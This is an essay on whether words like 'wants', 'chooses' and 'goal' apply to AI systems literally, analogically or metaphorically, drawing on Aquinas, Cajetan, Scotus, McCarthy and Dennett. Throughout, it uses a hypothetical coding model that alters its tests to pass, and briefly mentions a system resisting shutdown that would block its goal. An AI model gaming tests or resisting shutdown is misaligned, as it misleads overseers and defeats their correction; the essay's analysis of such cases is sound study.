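# Whether AI systems want, choose or have goals: literal, analogical and metaphorical senses

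## How one word can be said of different things

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence often describe AI systems with verbs that apply primarily to human beings, as in "the model wants the reward", "the model chose to cheat" and "the model pursues its goal". Some readers take these sentences as statements of fact, others as figures of speech that carry no information about the machine. Aristotle asked in the fourth century BC how a word made for one kind of thing can apply to another. Philosophers in the medieval universities, above all the Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), developed his remarks into a theory, largely because they needed to know what "good" and "wise" mean in sentences about God. The distinctions they drew also apply to sentences about machines.

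"The model" in such sentences is usually a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so its output can run a program, edit a file or send a message. The result comes back as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Training is the process that sets the parameters. In the first stage, an algorithm adjusts them until the model is good at predicting how a passage of text continues. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program, a human rater or a second model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model need not receive the reward as input. "Cheating" here means getting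 a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by altering the test that checks a piece of code instead of fixing the code.

Some people fear loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose behaviour harms them. They have a practical reason to talk about wants and goals, because they worry about situations that nobody has tried yet, and a list of what a system has done so far gives little guidance about those. Saying that a system pursues goal G gives some guidance, because it implies that the system will tend to take whichever available route leads to G and to avoid a shutdown that would block G. The usual reply is that machines want nothing and that "goal" is only a metaphor. Both sides tend to assume that a word is either literal or metaphorical, but the medieval theory has more than these two categories.

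### Univocal, equivocal and analogical terms

In the *Categories*, Aristotle sorts things by whether they share a definition as well as a name. A man and an ox are both called "animal", and the same definition applies to both. "Animal" is then univocal, meaning that it applies to both in exactly the same sense. A man and a figure in a painting can also both be called "animal", but the definitions differ because the figure is only paint in the shape of a living thing. Aristotle calls these two equivocally named.

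The example is awkward because the painted man is plainly named after the real one, whereas a river bank is not named after the bank that lends money. Boethius, the sixth-century translator through whom the Latin West knew Aristotle's logic, therefore separated chance equivocation from deliberate equivocation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, the stock example of chance equivocation was the Latin *canis*, which named a barking animal, a sea creature and a constellation. Later writers kept "purely equivocal" for chance cases. In this strict usage, an equivocal term has unrelated senses, while an analogical term has different but related senses, one of which is prior. Aquinas classed the painted animal as analogical and remarked that Aristotle had used "equivocal" broadly enough to include analogical terms.

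The standard illustration was "healthy", which Aquinas uses several times in New Advent's *Question 13. The names of God*, an English text of the part of his *Summa Theologiae* that deals with the problem. A dog is healthy when its body works as it should. A medicine is healthy because it causes health in the dog, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of that health (medieval physicians inspected urine to make a diagnosis). The definitions of healthy medicine and healthy urine therefore both mention the animal's health, while the definition of a healthy dog mentions neither medicine nor urine. Aquinas makes this one-way dependence the mark of an analogical term, in which one sense of the word has to appear in the definitions of its other senses. The dog is the primary case because the word applies to it first and people understand the other uses by reference to it.

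Nothing in the medicine resembles the dog's health, since a pill has no vital functions to be in good order. For this reason, the philosopher William Alston warns modern readers in *Aquinas on Theological Predication* not to take "analogical" to imply likeness. Two senses of a word can be related by likeness, but they can also be related in other ways, such as when one thing is the cause or sign of another.

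Aquinas argued that "wise" is neither univocal nor purely equivocal when said of God and humans. It cannot be univocal because a man's wisdom is a quality distinct from the man and from his other qualities, while God, on Aquinas's view, has no parts or separate qualities and simply is his wisdom. It cannot be purely equivocal because every argument from the created world to God would then commit a fallacy, using one word for two unrelated things. The second reason also applies to machines. If "goal" had an unrelated meaning when people applied it to machines, as "bank" does when they apply it to the side of a river, then what they know about creatures with goals would give them no reason to expect anything of a machine. Anyone who argues from such creatures to machines therefore has to deny that the term is purely equivocal, and so does anyone who calls it a metaphor, since a metaphor rests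 on a likeness.

### What a word signifies, and the manner in which it signifies

Aquinas held that some words apply to God literally, even though people learnt all their words from creatures. He distinguished what a word signifies from how it signifies it. "Good" signifies a perfection, but its grammar comes from the way people talk about creatures, which are distinct from their goodness and can lose it. Because "God is good" has the same grammatical form as "Socrates is good", it seems to imply that God, too, is distinct from his goodness and could lose it. Aquinas rejected that implication but still attributed the perfection to God.

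Some words can apply to God only metaphorically because a bodily condition is part of what they signify. "Stone", for example, signifies a material thing, and nothing of that meaning remains if one takes away the matter. "Living", "good" and "being" can apply to God literally because what they signify includes no such condition. At most, their grammar suggests one, which affects only their manner of signifying.

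The same procedure can apply to "The model wants the reward." The singular subject and present-tense verb suggest one continuing individual in a standing inner state, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, each in a different conversation. That mismatch may concern only the manner of signifying. A harder question, and the source of much of the disagreement about the sentence, is whether a living body or a felt lack is part of what "want" signifies, as matter is part of what "stone" signifies, or only part of how people and dogs happen to want things.

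A word's first use does not settle its meaning. Aquinas repeats an old and fanciful etymology that traces *lapis*, the Latin for "stone", to hurting the foot, but he remarks that the word was never meant to signify whatever hurts the foot. A better example is the English word "goal", which named the end of a racecourse before it named anything in a mind. So even if speakers first applied a word to human beings, that does not show that being human is part of its meaning. Aquinas also claimed that words like "good" have two orders of priority. People apply them first to creatures, which they know first, but the perfection itself belongs first to God, from whom creatures have it. Alston doubts that the second order has anything to do with words and sees it as only a claim about causes. For sentences about machines, the first order is the one that matters, because it shows which use explains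 the others.

### Cajetan's division of 1498

Aquinas never wrote a treatise on analogy. He classified its kinds in passing, and differently in different books. The most influential system came from Thomas de Vio, an Italian Dominican known as Cajetan. He set it out in a short work of 1498, translated into English as *The Analogy of Names and the Concept of Being* (1953), where he complained that ignorance of analogy was causing errors in other sciences. He soon set aside one kind, in which a word has the same definition for things of higher and lower rank. A man is a higher sort of body than a stone, but "body" has one definition for both, so a logician may treat it as univocal. Only the remaining kinds matter for "wants" and "chooses".

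In analogy of attribution, we apply a word for one thing to a second thing because the second is the cause, sign or product of the first, or is related to it in a similar way. Food, for example, is called healthy because it causes health in an animal, but only the animal has health in itself. Alston points out that this pattern is common in ordinary speech. An academic salary is earned by academic work, and an academic building is one where such work goes on.

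Analogy of proper proportionality goes back to the original meaning of the Greek *analogia*, an equality of ratios, such as 6 is to 3 as 4 is to 2. Outside mathematics, it compares two relations. We say that the eye sees a colour and the intellect "sees" a point because understanding is to the intellect as bodily sight is to the eye. Each has, in its own way, what the word names, and neither has to cause the other or be a sign of it.

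Like an analogy, a metaphor rests on a likeness between relations, which is why people confuse the two. Aquinas's examples of metaphor are a smiling meadow and God as a lion. A flowering meadow has a beauty like that of a human smile, and God shows strength in his works as a lion does in his. But neither description is literally true, because a meadow has no face or gladness to express, and God is not an animal.

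The last two kinds differ in whether the thing really has what the word names. Cajetan found authority for this distinction in Aquinas's *De Veritate*, a set of disputed questions from the 1250s. Joshua Hochschild (2013) lays out the relevant passage in a table in *Proportionality and Divine Naming*. In the table, a term is metaphorical when its definition as applied to one thing implies something that cannot be in the other. "Lion" is a metaphor when said of God because it implies an animal's body. A term is properly analogical when its definition implies nothing that cannot be in both, as with "being" and "good". A metaphor can still convey a truth on this account. If Aquinas is right about God, someone who hears God called a lion can correctly infer that God acts with strength, but not that God has a lion's body.

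Alston illustrates proportionality with a computer. Its relation to the material it displays on its monitor is roughly like a person's relation to information she recalls, and this likeness supports related senses of "remember". He also raises an objection that applies equally to "goal". If two relations are alike, we should be able to say how they are alike, and then coin a term that applies to both cases in the same sense. "Stores information and produces it later on demand" might do for memory. Alston replies that "remember" would still be analogical, but he grants that more exact talk could then replace it. Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas have denied that this is always possible, and their favourite exception is "being". They hold that a horse and a colour each exist in the manner of their kind, and that no neutral sense of "exist" covers both. It matters whether "goal" is like "remember"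 or like "being", because an exact common definition would let an argument proceed without settling how the ordinary word applies.

### Disputes over the division

Ralph McInerny, an American philosopher in Aquinas's tradition, argued from the 1960s onwards that Cajetan had misread Aquinas. Cajetan counted proportionality as analogy in the strict sense because he thought it alone places the quality in each thing that bears the name. He called attribution analogy only in a loose sense. McInerny thought this confused logic with metaphysics. On his reading, analogy of names is a doctrine about how words signify, and Aquinas uses "healthy" as a model of analogy in the strict sense. Whether each thing has the quality within itself is a separate question.

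McInerny therefore distinguished metaphors from analogical terms by usage. Aquinas once asked whether "light" applies properly to things of the mind, as when people see a matter in a new light. St Ambrose had thought it a metaphor, and St Augustine had thought it proper. On McInerny's reading, both were partly right. As long as "light" means what makes bodies visible to the eye, the mind's light is a metaphor, but once speakers have widened the word to mean whatever makes a thing manifest, it applies to the mind properly. To judge "the model pursues its goal" by Cajetan's test, a person has to find out something about the model. McInerny's test also requires finding out whether English speakers have by now widened "goal" to cover machines.

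Scholars still disagree about how to interpret Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Dewan replied that McInerny had overlooked direct statements in a passage on which his case depends, and had left out words in it that favour Cajetan. Bernard Montagnes criticised Cajetan on different grounds in 1963, arguing that Aquinas tried out the doctrine of *De Veritate* and soon gave it up. Hochschild compares six passages and finds no uniform teaching from which the *De Veritate* passage could depart. Aquinas uses "healthy" and "being" to illustrate the same kind of analogy in one book and different kinds in another, and Hochschild concludes that he adapted his classification to the question he was discussing.

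Alston finds no comparison of ratios in the main discussions of the two *Summas* and takes "God is good" as attribution, but of a special sort, since for Aquinas the cause of a perfection must itself possess it in a higher way. Aquinas explicitly denies that "God is good" means only "God causes goodness", because God also causes bodies and nobody infers that God is a body. If Alston is right, the second thing in an attribution sometimes has the quality and sometimes, as with food, lacks it. Calling a use of a word "attribution" then doesn't settle whether the thing has what the word names, and one has to look at the case. This is the part of the dispute that affects sentences about machines. Cajetan's test remains usable whatever Aquinas thought of it, provided that one first says what the word names, and McInerny's example of "light" shows how much the result depends on that step.

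James Ross, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania, had a more radical objection. He accepted the medieval logicians' observations but rejected their explanation, which was that a word stands for a concept in the mind and has a fixed meaning before it is used in a sentence. Ross thought the sense of a word depends on the words around it. "Collect" changes slightly in meaning when people collect books, friends, debts or barnacles, without anybody deciding that it should. He explained this with two principles. "Linguistic inertia" means that a word keeps its meaning from one use to the next unless something in the context makes a difference, and "linguistic force" means that its meaning adapts where the old one would make an unacceptable combination. A speaker's intention is not enough to fix the resulting meaning. On this view, a researcher who writes that a model "wants" something,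 and adds that she means it loosely, has less control over the sense of her sentence than she may think.

Ross distinguishes the kinds by which near synonyms can replace the word in each use. When two uses are merely equivocal, as in charging an enemy and charging an account, they share no near synonyms. In analogy of proportionality, some near synonyms fit both uses. The same is true of metaphor, but certain words that could replace the literal use cannot replace the metaphorical one, though part of what they imply carries over. "Go after" can replace "pursue" both when a hound pursues a fox and when a model pursues a high score, while "run after" fits only the hound. The shared synonym rules out mere equivocation, but this evidence is hardly enough to decide between analogy and metaphor.

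On Ross's account, a verdict on "wants" in one sentence about a machine may not hold for the next. When programmers say that a function "wants" a number as its input, they mean only that it will fail without one. A verdict on that use doesn't settle "the model wants the reward", or vice versa. Ross's tests measure how words combine, so they cannot reveal what goes on in a system. If the dispute is about whether the system has a particular feature, substituting words will clarify the question but not answer it.

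### Scotus on when a concept is one

The Franciscan John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308) distrusted the whole middle category between univocal and equivocal terms. In his early logical works he held that "being" was equivocal by chance. Later he came to think that metaphysics and theology would be impossible without a single concept of being, and he declared the term univocal. He needed a definition of univocity that did not require the things named to share a common nature, so he based it on how a concept functions in reasoning. Joshua Hochschild (2007) reports the definition from Cajetan's treatise in *Cajetan on Scotus on Univocity*. A concept is univocal if it has enough unity that affirming and denying it of the same thing is a contradiction. It must also be able to serve as the middle term of a syllogism, which is the term that the two premises share and that must keep its sense for the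 conclusion to follow. In a medieval textbook example, the argument fails because "healthy" changes sense between the premises: everything healthy is an animal, this urine is healthy, therefore this urine is an animal.

By the contradiction test, two people who contradict each other share a concept, however differently they would define it in detail. Suppose that one engineer says a model has a goal and another says it has none. If the first means that its actions tend towards a certain outcome, and the second that it has no conscious purpose, they have not contradicted each other and both may be right. Aquinas reasoned in much the same way about idols. A pagan who says that an idol is God and a Catholic who denies it do disagree, so both must be using "God" in one sense, that of the true God. Aquinas added that a word keeps its sense whether the speaker applies it truly or falsely. Somebody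 who mistakenly believes that a chatbot longs for company, in the ordinary sense of longing, and says so is therefore making a false literal claim rather than a metaphorical one.

Scotus's best-known argument for a single concept of being is that a person can be certain that something exists while doubting whether it is finite or infinite, so her concept of being must differ from her concepts of finite and infinite being. Similarly, an observer may be quite sure that a system steers towards an outcome but quite unsure whether it experiences doing so, which suggests that her concept of steering towards an outcome leaves open whether there is any experience. This does not show that "goal" has this neutral meaning in ordinary speech.

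Late medieval nominalist logicians concluded that so-called analogical terms are all either metaphors or plain equivocations, which is close to the modern verdict of "only a metaphor". Cajetan replied that a term of proper proportionality can meet both of Scotus's conditions without being univocal. Scotus's conditions are useful even to a reader who takes no side, because they test whether a word's meaning is unified enough for the argument in which it occurs.

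### The order in which to judge a sentence

The analysis starts with a word's primary case, because the definition of every other use refers back to it. For "the model wants the reward", the first step is to describe what wanting is in a person or a dog, then separate the parts of that description that belong to the word's meaning from those that only describe how animals want things. "Reward" needs the same treatment. In its primary case, a reward is something a person receives for a service and is usually glad to have. The number used to adjust a model's parameters is a reward only in a distantly related sense, if at all.

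The next step is to decide in which sense the word is used. It may be used univocally, equivocally, by attribution, by proper proportionality or metaphorically, and these senses differ most sharply in whether the system has what the word names. Aquinas took this step for things without minds, such as arrows and clocks, and for the anger of God. The answer may differ for the three sentences at the start. A system could pursue a goal in a proper sense but not choose in any proper sense, because choosing may include more than pursuing does.

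Next, one has to look at how the sentence is used. In a news report it may only describe an episode vividly. As a premise in an argument about loss of control, it has to support a conclusion, so a word such as "wants" must have the same sense there as in the accompanying premise. That sense may be much weaker than the full human one. The system's lack of feeling does not weaken an argument that depends only on the system tending to act against a shutdown that stands in the way of a certain outcome, but it defeats an argument that relies on resentment or ambition.

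An investigator examines the behaviour last, once it is clear what to look for. The property that most often matters is behavioural goal-directedness, a pattern in which a system's actions tend to bring about a certain outcome and change when a different action would bring it about, whatever its internal workings. A model that edits a test file once may have learned a trick that happened to score well in training. To test for goal-directedness, the investigator can lock the file, offer another way to get the same score, or make honest work score just as high, and see whether the model's actions change accordingly.

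## What Aquinas says of arrows, clocks and the anger of God

Aquinas wrote at length about things that move towards an end without having a mind, and about what people mean when they say that a being without feelings has one. Both discussions start from his account of wanting in humans, which is the primary case.

### Wanting in its primary case

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947), the standard translation by the English Dominicans, Aquinas writes that everything in nature tends towards whatever completes it and rests once it has it. In the physics of his day, a stone did this by falling to the ground and staying there. A being with an intellect does something similar with a good that it has understood, and Aquinas calls this inclination the will. In the earlier *Summa contra Gentiles*, available in English from the online library CCEL, he defines the will more briefly as "the appetite of a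 fore-known end" and says that it tends only towards what is understood as good.

A person can want something as good even if it is not morally good. In *The Tendency to Good and the Will* (*De Veritate*, question 22), Aquinas says that a man who fornicates seeks pleasure and does not intend the wrongness of the act. He even allows that someone in misery can want not to exist, because an end to the misery looks good to her. Wanting something therefore requires both seeing it as good in some respect and being inclined towards it for that reason. A person may want it for itself or for the sake of something else, as a patient wants bitter medicine only for the sake of health.

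Aquinas considered the objection that God has no will, since appetite seems to be for what one does not have, and God lacks nothing. He answered that seeking what is absent is only one act of the will, which also loves and delights in what it already has. God also has no body, so for Aquinas neither a lack nor a body is part of what "will" signifies. A word's origin doesn't fix its meaning, so the English verb "want" need not imply a lack either, even though it first meant "to lack" and still does in "found wanting".

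Having a will still requires grasping something as good. Aquinas denies that anything without reason has a will, because the will's object is the good in general. A person can compare food, sleep and friendship as goods, while a sheep goes for the grass in front of it.

Aquinas holds that even things without knowledge have appetite. Matchulat, in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*, notes that he uses the Latin words for "appetite" and "inclination" interchangeably. Animals have sense appetite, an inclination towards things they perceive, and even a stone has natural appetite. In *De Veritate* he explains the verb *appetere* as *ad aliquid petere*, to strive for something, and applies it to things that know nothing. An objector argues that knowledge comes before appetite in animals, so a thing without knowledge should have no appetite. Aquinas agrees that appetite follows knowledge,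 but replies that the knowledge may belong to whoever directs the thing. He rejects the answer some others gave, that all things have a kind of knowledge. He treats pleasure differently because it includes knowledge of the good that pleases, so a stone that has reached the ground does not enjoy being there.

Aquinas would agree with a critic who says that a program cannot want anything because it understands nothing, if wanting means having a will. But he would not have concluded that the program has no tendency towards anything.

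### The arrow and the archer

Aquinas's best-known example of things that tend towards an end without knowing it is in the last of his five arguments for the existence of God. He observes that natural bodies lack intelligence, yet always or nearly always act in the same way, so as to get the best result. He infers that they must reach their end "not fortuitously, but designedly" (Dominican translation, reprinted in *The Five Ways*). But a thing without intelligence, he argues, cannot move towards an end unless a being with knowledge directs it, "as the arrow is shot to its mark by the archer". He concludes that some intelligent being directs all natural things.

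"Designedly" is a strong translation of the Latin *intentione*. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, translates it as "by a tendency". With that translation, the argument introduces a mind only in its next step. Weigel also gives the Latin for what these bodies lack, *cognitione*, which is broader than intelligence because Aquinas counts an animal's perception as cognition too.

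In the *Summa Contra Gentiles* Aquinas says that the target is the end of both the archer and the arrow. By a thing's end people mean whatever its inclination tends towards, and they say that it attains this end or fails to, whether or not it knows anything. On this usage a machine can have an end, and can succeed or fail, without knowing about it. This is a limited concession, because the arrow's end comes entirely from the archer.

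He draws the contrast more fully in a later part of *The Summa Theologica*. He argues that every agent acts for an end, since a thing with no tendency to any particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. A thing may move itself to its end, as a human being does, or something else may move it there, as an archer moves an arrow. Only a being that knows the end as an end can direct itself, because that means ordering its own action towards the end. But a man who acts on someone else's command need not know what the action is for, and Aquinas compares him in that respect with creatures that lack reason.

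"The arrow is trying to hit the target" comes closest to an analogy of attribution, because the archer does the trying and the arrow's flight is only the result. The arrow's purpose is extrinsic, meaning that a maker or user gives it, whereas a thing has an intrinsic purpose by its own nature. Something with an extrinsic purpose can still adapt its behaviour. For example, a guided missile gets its purpose from the people who launch it, but it changes course when the target ship turns.

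### The hound and the clock

Aquinas mentions clocks in an article on whether animals choose, in New Advent's *Choice, which is an act of the will*. He answers some good arguments that they do. An animal desires some things for the sake of others, and a sheep eats one grass and refuses another, which looks like preference. The best argument is an ancient story about a hound that follows a stag to a three-way fork in the road. The hound sniffs at the first two roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, "as though he were reasoning by way of exclusion".

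Aquinas denies that the hound chooses. Choosing means taking one thing in preference to another, so it requires an appetite that could go to several things, and he thinks an animal's appetite is fixed by nature on one particular thing. A sheep that meets suitable grass moves towards it without choosing, as fire moves upwards. The human will is fixed only on the good in general, or happiness. It can take or leave any particular good, because reason can find something attractive and something lacking in each. Choice is also about means, so a physician, as a physician, chooses the treatment but not whether to aim at health.

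Aquinas explains the hound's apparent logic by arguing that the power of a mover shows in the movement of what it moves. An arrow flies straight at its target "as though it were endowed with reason to direct its course", and the reason is the archer's. He finds the same order in "clocks and all engines put together by the art of man" (clocks were probably driven by water when he wrote, around 1270). Natural things, he says, stand to God's art as artificial things stand to human art. The hound's cleverness is therefore real, but the reasoning behind it belongs to God, who gave hounds their nature.

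Aquinas compares the hound with the clock only with respect to the source of the order in their movements. He holds that a hound, unlike a clock, perceives the trail and has a sense appetite for the stag. The comparison shows that orderly, apparently reasoned behaviour doesn't prove that the thing behaving is itself reasoning. To conclude that animals don't choose, he adds the evidence that all animals of one nature act in the same way.

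This evidence of uniformity is weak, since two dogs can behave quite differently. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* goes further, using Aquinas's own psychology of action to argue that animals intend, deliberate and choose in analogous ways that are nonrational and imperfectly voluntary. If so, "choose" may apply to a hound in a related sense, though it lacks reason. Uniformity is also a poor test of whether machines choose. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so two copies given the same task may act differently, but a random draw is not the freedom Aquinas meant when he said that a person can take or leave a particular good.

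### Nature and artefact

In *De Veritate*, Aquinas explains why a stone has an appetite for the end it moves towards but an arrow does not, although neither knows its end. The archer drives the arrow without giving it a form, or inner constitution, that would make the inclination its own. Aquinas calls such motion "violent", meaning that it comes wholly from outside. The stone's fall has a source in the stone itself, because God gave it heaviness. Aquinas says that natural things "in a way" go to their ends themselves and are not merely led there by something else.

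An inclination can therefore be a thing's own even though someone else put it there. *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas* (2012) makes this central to Aquinas's view of nature, in which natural things have their own causal integrity and God's providence works through it. So Aquinas would not deny that a thing has an inclination just because somebody made it that way. Otherwise he would also have to deny that stones and sheep have inclinations, since God made them.

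Aquinas still separates artefacts from natural things. In his commentary on the second book of Aristotle's *Physics*, translated as *The Principles of Natural Science*, he defines a nature as an inner source of motion and rest that belongs to a thing in its own right. Animals, plants, earth and fire have one, while a bed or a coat has one only through its material. A dropped knife falls because it is iron, not because it is a knife. Aquinas also reports an argument from the Greek sophist Antiphon, who said that if a buried bed rotted and sprouted, wood would come up and not a bed, so the nature of a thing is its matter. Aquinas rejects that conclusion for natural things, since a man does come from a man, but he accepts that the shape of the bed belongs to art.

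*Lecture 46*, a set of teaching notes, retells Aristotle's example of timber with the shipwright's skill inside it. Such timber would turn into a ship unaided, and Aristotle thought nature works in much the same way. Ordinary wood needs a shipwright, and Aquinas says that no artefact has in itself the source of its own making. In New Advent's *The government of things in general*, he writes that creatures receive their nature from God, and that whatever they receive from man on top of that nature is "somewhat violent".

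### A trained system beside the arrow and the clock

A trained AI system is not much like the arrow. An arrow keeps nothing of the archer's aim after it lands, but training changes a model's parameters, which go on shaping what the model does in situations its trainers never saw. In this respect the model resembles the stone with its heaviness, because what it has received stays in it and produces its later behaviour.

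A clock is closer to a model than an arrow is, because its order also lies in an arrangement that keeps working after the maker has left. But a clockmaker knows what each wheel is for, whereas the engineers who trained a model mostly cannot say what a given parameter does. Nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line. The engineers chose the examples, the tasks and the scoring method, and an algorithm set the parameters. Aquinas traced the cleverness of an engine to the reasoning of its maker. When a model passes a test in a way none of its makers had thought of, they never did that reasoning themselves, so his explanation applies only indirectly, through the training they designed.

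Aquinas holds that a directed thing inclines to whatever its director intends, as an arrow goes to the target at which the archer aims. But suppose that engineers want working code and reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and that the model comes to alter the tests. It now reliably tends towards something its makers did not intend. The engineers could be said to have aimed at the wrong target, since they rewarded passing the tests and got it, or the model could be said to have acquired an inclination that is not theirs.

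The mismatch alone is not enough to support the second description. A badly made clock may gain five minutes every day, against its maker's intention, and nobody concludes that it has a purpose of its own. The model would differ from the clock if it switched to another route when somebody blocked the one it had been using, since the clock has no other way of gaining five minutes.

Training also bears on one step in Aquinas's reasoning about nature. Some ancient philosophers held that well-suited effects come from prior causes that nobody arranged to produce them. Aquinas follows Aristotle in replying that such effects would then be accidents and would happen rarely, not most of the time. In training, however, an algorithm repeatedly favours whatever scored well, and this can produce a steady tendency that nobody planned. A defender of Aquinas can answer that people chose the score, so there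 is still a mind in the background. That is true, but people can choose a score without intending the tendency it produces, so regular motion towards an outcome is poor evidence that anyone intended it. Biologists make a similar point about natural selection, where nobody chose a score.

A strict follower of Aquinas will still class the system with the clock, because the computer's natural inclinations are those of its metal and silicon. The trained pattern is added to material that already exists, as the shape of a knife is added to iron, and engineers can copy it onto other machines. It therefore seems more like a design than like the heaviness of a stone. A 2024 essay in Public Discourse, by a philosopher who had taught Aquinas's treatise on angels alongside classic papers on AI, concludes that a large language model has no purposes of its own. The essay argues that artefacts and social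 institutions serve purposes without having any of their own, and that people are tempted to project purposes onto things when they cannot see how they work.

The warning about projection is fair, since people are tempted to see purposes in the system but not in a saucepan. But a hidden mechanism is not evidence that the system lacks purposes. The essay's argument concerns the will, meaning purposes that a being sets for itself, understands and puts in order. It does not rule out the weaker claim that the system has an inclination in roughly the way a stone has heaviness.

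Experiments can show whether a tendency stays in the system and produces its behaviour when nobody is directing it. A separate question is whether the system is a single thing with a nature, so that the tendency is properly its own. The answer depends on whether one accepts Aquinas's division between natural things and artefacts. Someone who only has to predict what the system will do can leave this second question open.

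### The anger of God

The Bible often calls God angry. Aquinas could not take this literally, because he understood anger as a passion, a movement of sense appetite that involves a change in the body, and God has no body. In CCEL's *Whether the will of expression is to be distinguished in God?*, he explains that people apply the names of human passions to God "because of a likeness in the effect". An angry man usually punishes, so punishment is a sign of anger in him. God also punishes, so people call this punishment anger.

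When God is called angry, the metaphor carries over the punishment from the human case but none of the passion, since Aquinas says that anger is never properly in God. Someone who hears that God is angry and expects a punishment has understood the sentence, and if God does punish, she has learned something true from it.

In New Advent's *The names of God*, Aquinas discusses the metaphors of a smiling meadow and of God as a lion. A hearer can infer from the lion metaphor that God will act strongly, but can't infer from the smile what the meadow will do. Aquinas also says that a metaphor conveys part of what a word signifies, as when people call a strong man an Achilles. Calling God angry conveys the characteristic effect of anger, so it is the closest of the three metaphors to "the model wants the reward".

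For Aquinas, God has no passions, so calling God angry doesn't support any inference that depends on passion. An angry man may cool down by evening, strike the wrong person or give way to flattery because of the passion in him, but none of this can be inferred about God. If "wants" is the same kind of metaphor when people say that a model wants a high score, they can infer that the model does the sort of thing a person who wanted one would do, but not that it will feel frustrated when it fails, grow tired of trying or be content once it succeeds.

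A metaphor can also convey new information. *Analogy as Higher-Order Metaphor in Aquinas* (Masson, 2009) discusses the philosopher Max Black's example "The chairman plowed through the discussion". People who attended the meeting may find the comparison apt, and anyone who missed it learns how the meeting went. The paper is mainly about a dispute over whether Aquinas separated metaphor from analogy as sharply as his followers have. The theologian Otto-Hermann Pesch had called analogy a "higher-order metaphor" because words such as "life" fall so far short of God. Masson accepts the phrase only for statements that force a change in a whole network of concepts, such as Newton's claim that the same mechanical laws apply to the heavens and the earth. He keeps Aquinas's distinction between "God is my rock", which is figurative, and "God is simple", which Aquinas meant properly, so on his account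 too we can still ask whether a word applies to a thing properly.

In the article on divine anger, Aquinas applies the word "will" to God both properly and metaphorically. God has a will in the proper sense. People also call a divine command God's will, as in "Thy will be done", but this use is metaphorical, based on the fact that a human being who gives an order usually wants people to obey it. Aquinas warns against inferring a state in God from what would express that state in a human being. Punishment "is not a sign that there is anger in God", and people call it anger only because it expresses anger in human beings. The same warning applies to a chatbot that produces the sentence "I want to help you". In a person those words normally express a wish. That likeness is a reason to call the chatbot's words an expression of wanting, but it is not yet evidence that the chatbot has a wish.

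A metaphor from effects also gives limited help with prediction. Aquinas says that "anger", said of God, signifies the punishment itself. The word therefore describes what God does without giving a cause that would lead us to expect more of it. Aquinas could supply a cause separately, because he thought that God has a will in the proper sense and punishes out of justice. Read in the same way, "the model wants the reward" correctly describes the model as having acted like somebody who wanted the reward. Whether it will do so again tomorrow, with the test file locked, depends on what in the system produced the behaviour, which the metaphor does not identify.

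## Which sense "wants" has when said of an AI system

Suppose a coding model alters the tests that check its work, and an engineer explains this by saying that the model wants a high score. Depending on the sense of "wants", her sentence may describe the model, the people who built it, or only a resemblance between the model's behaviour and that of someone who wants something. The medieval theory allows five answers, and philosophers, computer scientists and theologians have defended something close to each, though hardly any use its terms.

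### Univocal: one definition for people and machines

"Wants" is univocal if a single definition covers both a person and an AI system. John McCarthy came close to offering one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he argued that we may ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

His simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when the room is a degree too warm. He credited it with three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and that he defended it partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But the description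 shows that thermostats with quite different mechanisms have the same goal, which a circuit diagram leaves out.

The vocabulary also helped him when the upstairs of his own house became too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had tried to turn off the water but could not, because a valve was stuck. The vocabulary is more useful for a large program. Even someone who has the complete code usually cannot observe the program's present state, and a simulation may run far too slowly to be useful, but a description in terms of beliefs and goals may yield a prediction without a computer.

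The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if assuming a thing has beliefs and desires lets us predict its behaviour reliably and in detail, then it really does have them, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. For example, a person could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the details of its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will make a good move.

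Many philosophers think this view is too permissive. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, calls the general view interpretivism and objects that it ascribes mental states to artificial systems that lack them. John Searle, an American philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, told a story, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), about asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle said he admired his courage.

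McCarthy answered the charge that everything would end up with a mind by preferring the simplest ascription that accounts for what a thing does. A stone does nothing, so it gets no beliefs. Complexity is not enough to justify ascribing beliefs either. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car is more complicated than a thermostat.

A more serious objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next one. The intentional stance would work as well on this machine as on a person, yet the machine seems to contain nothing that could be a belief or a desire. Dennett's defenders can reply that the table of replies would be too large to fit in the universe, and that any machine small enough to exist would need some internal organisation to produce the same behaviour.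 This is a good reply about real machines, but anyone who gives it accepts that internal organisation matters.

McCarthy thought so too, unlike Dennett. He rejected purely behavioural definitions because one mental state can stop another from showing, as when politeness keeps someone from telling you he thinks you are stupid. He instead proposed assigning beliefs to a machine's internal states and judging the assignment as a whole. The assignment is good if the beliefs change sensibly with new information and are mostly consistent, and if the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.

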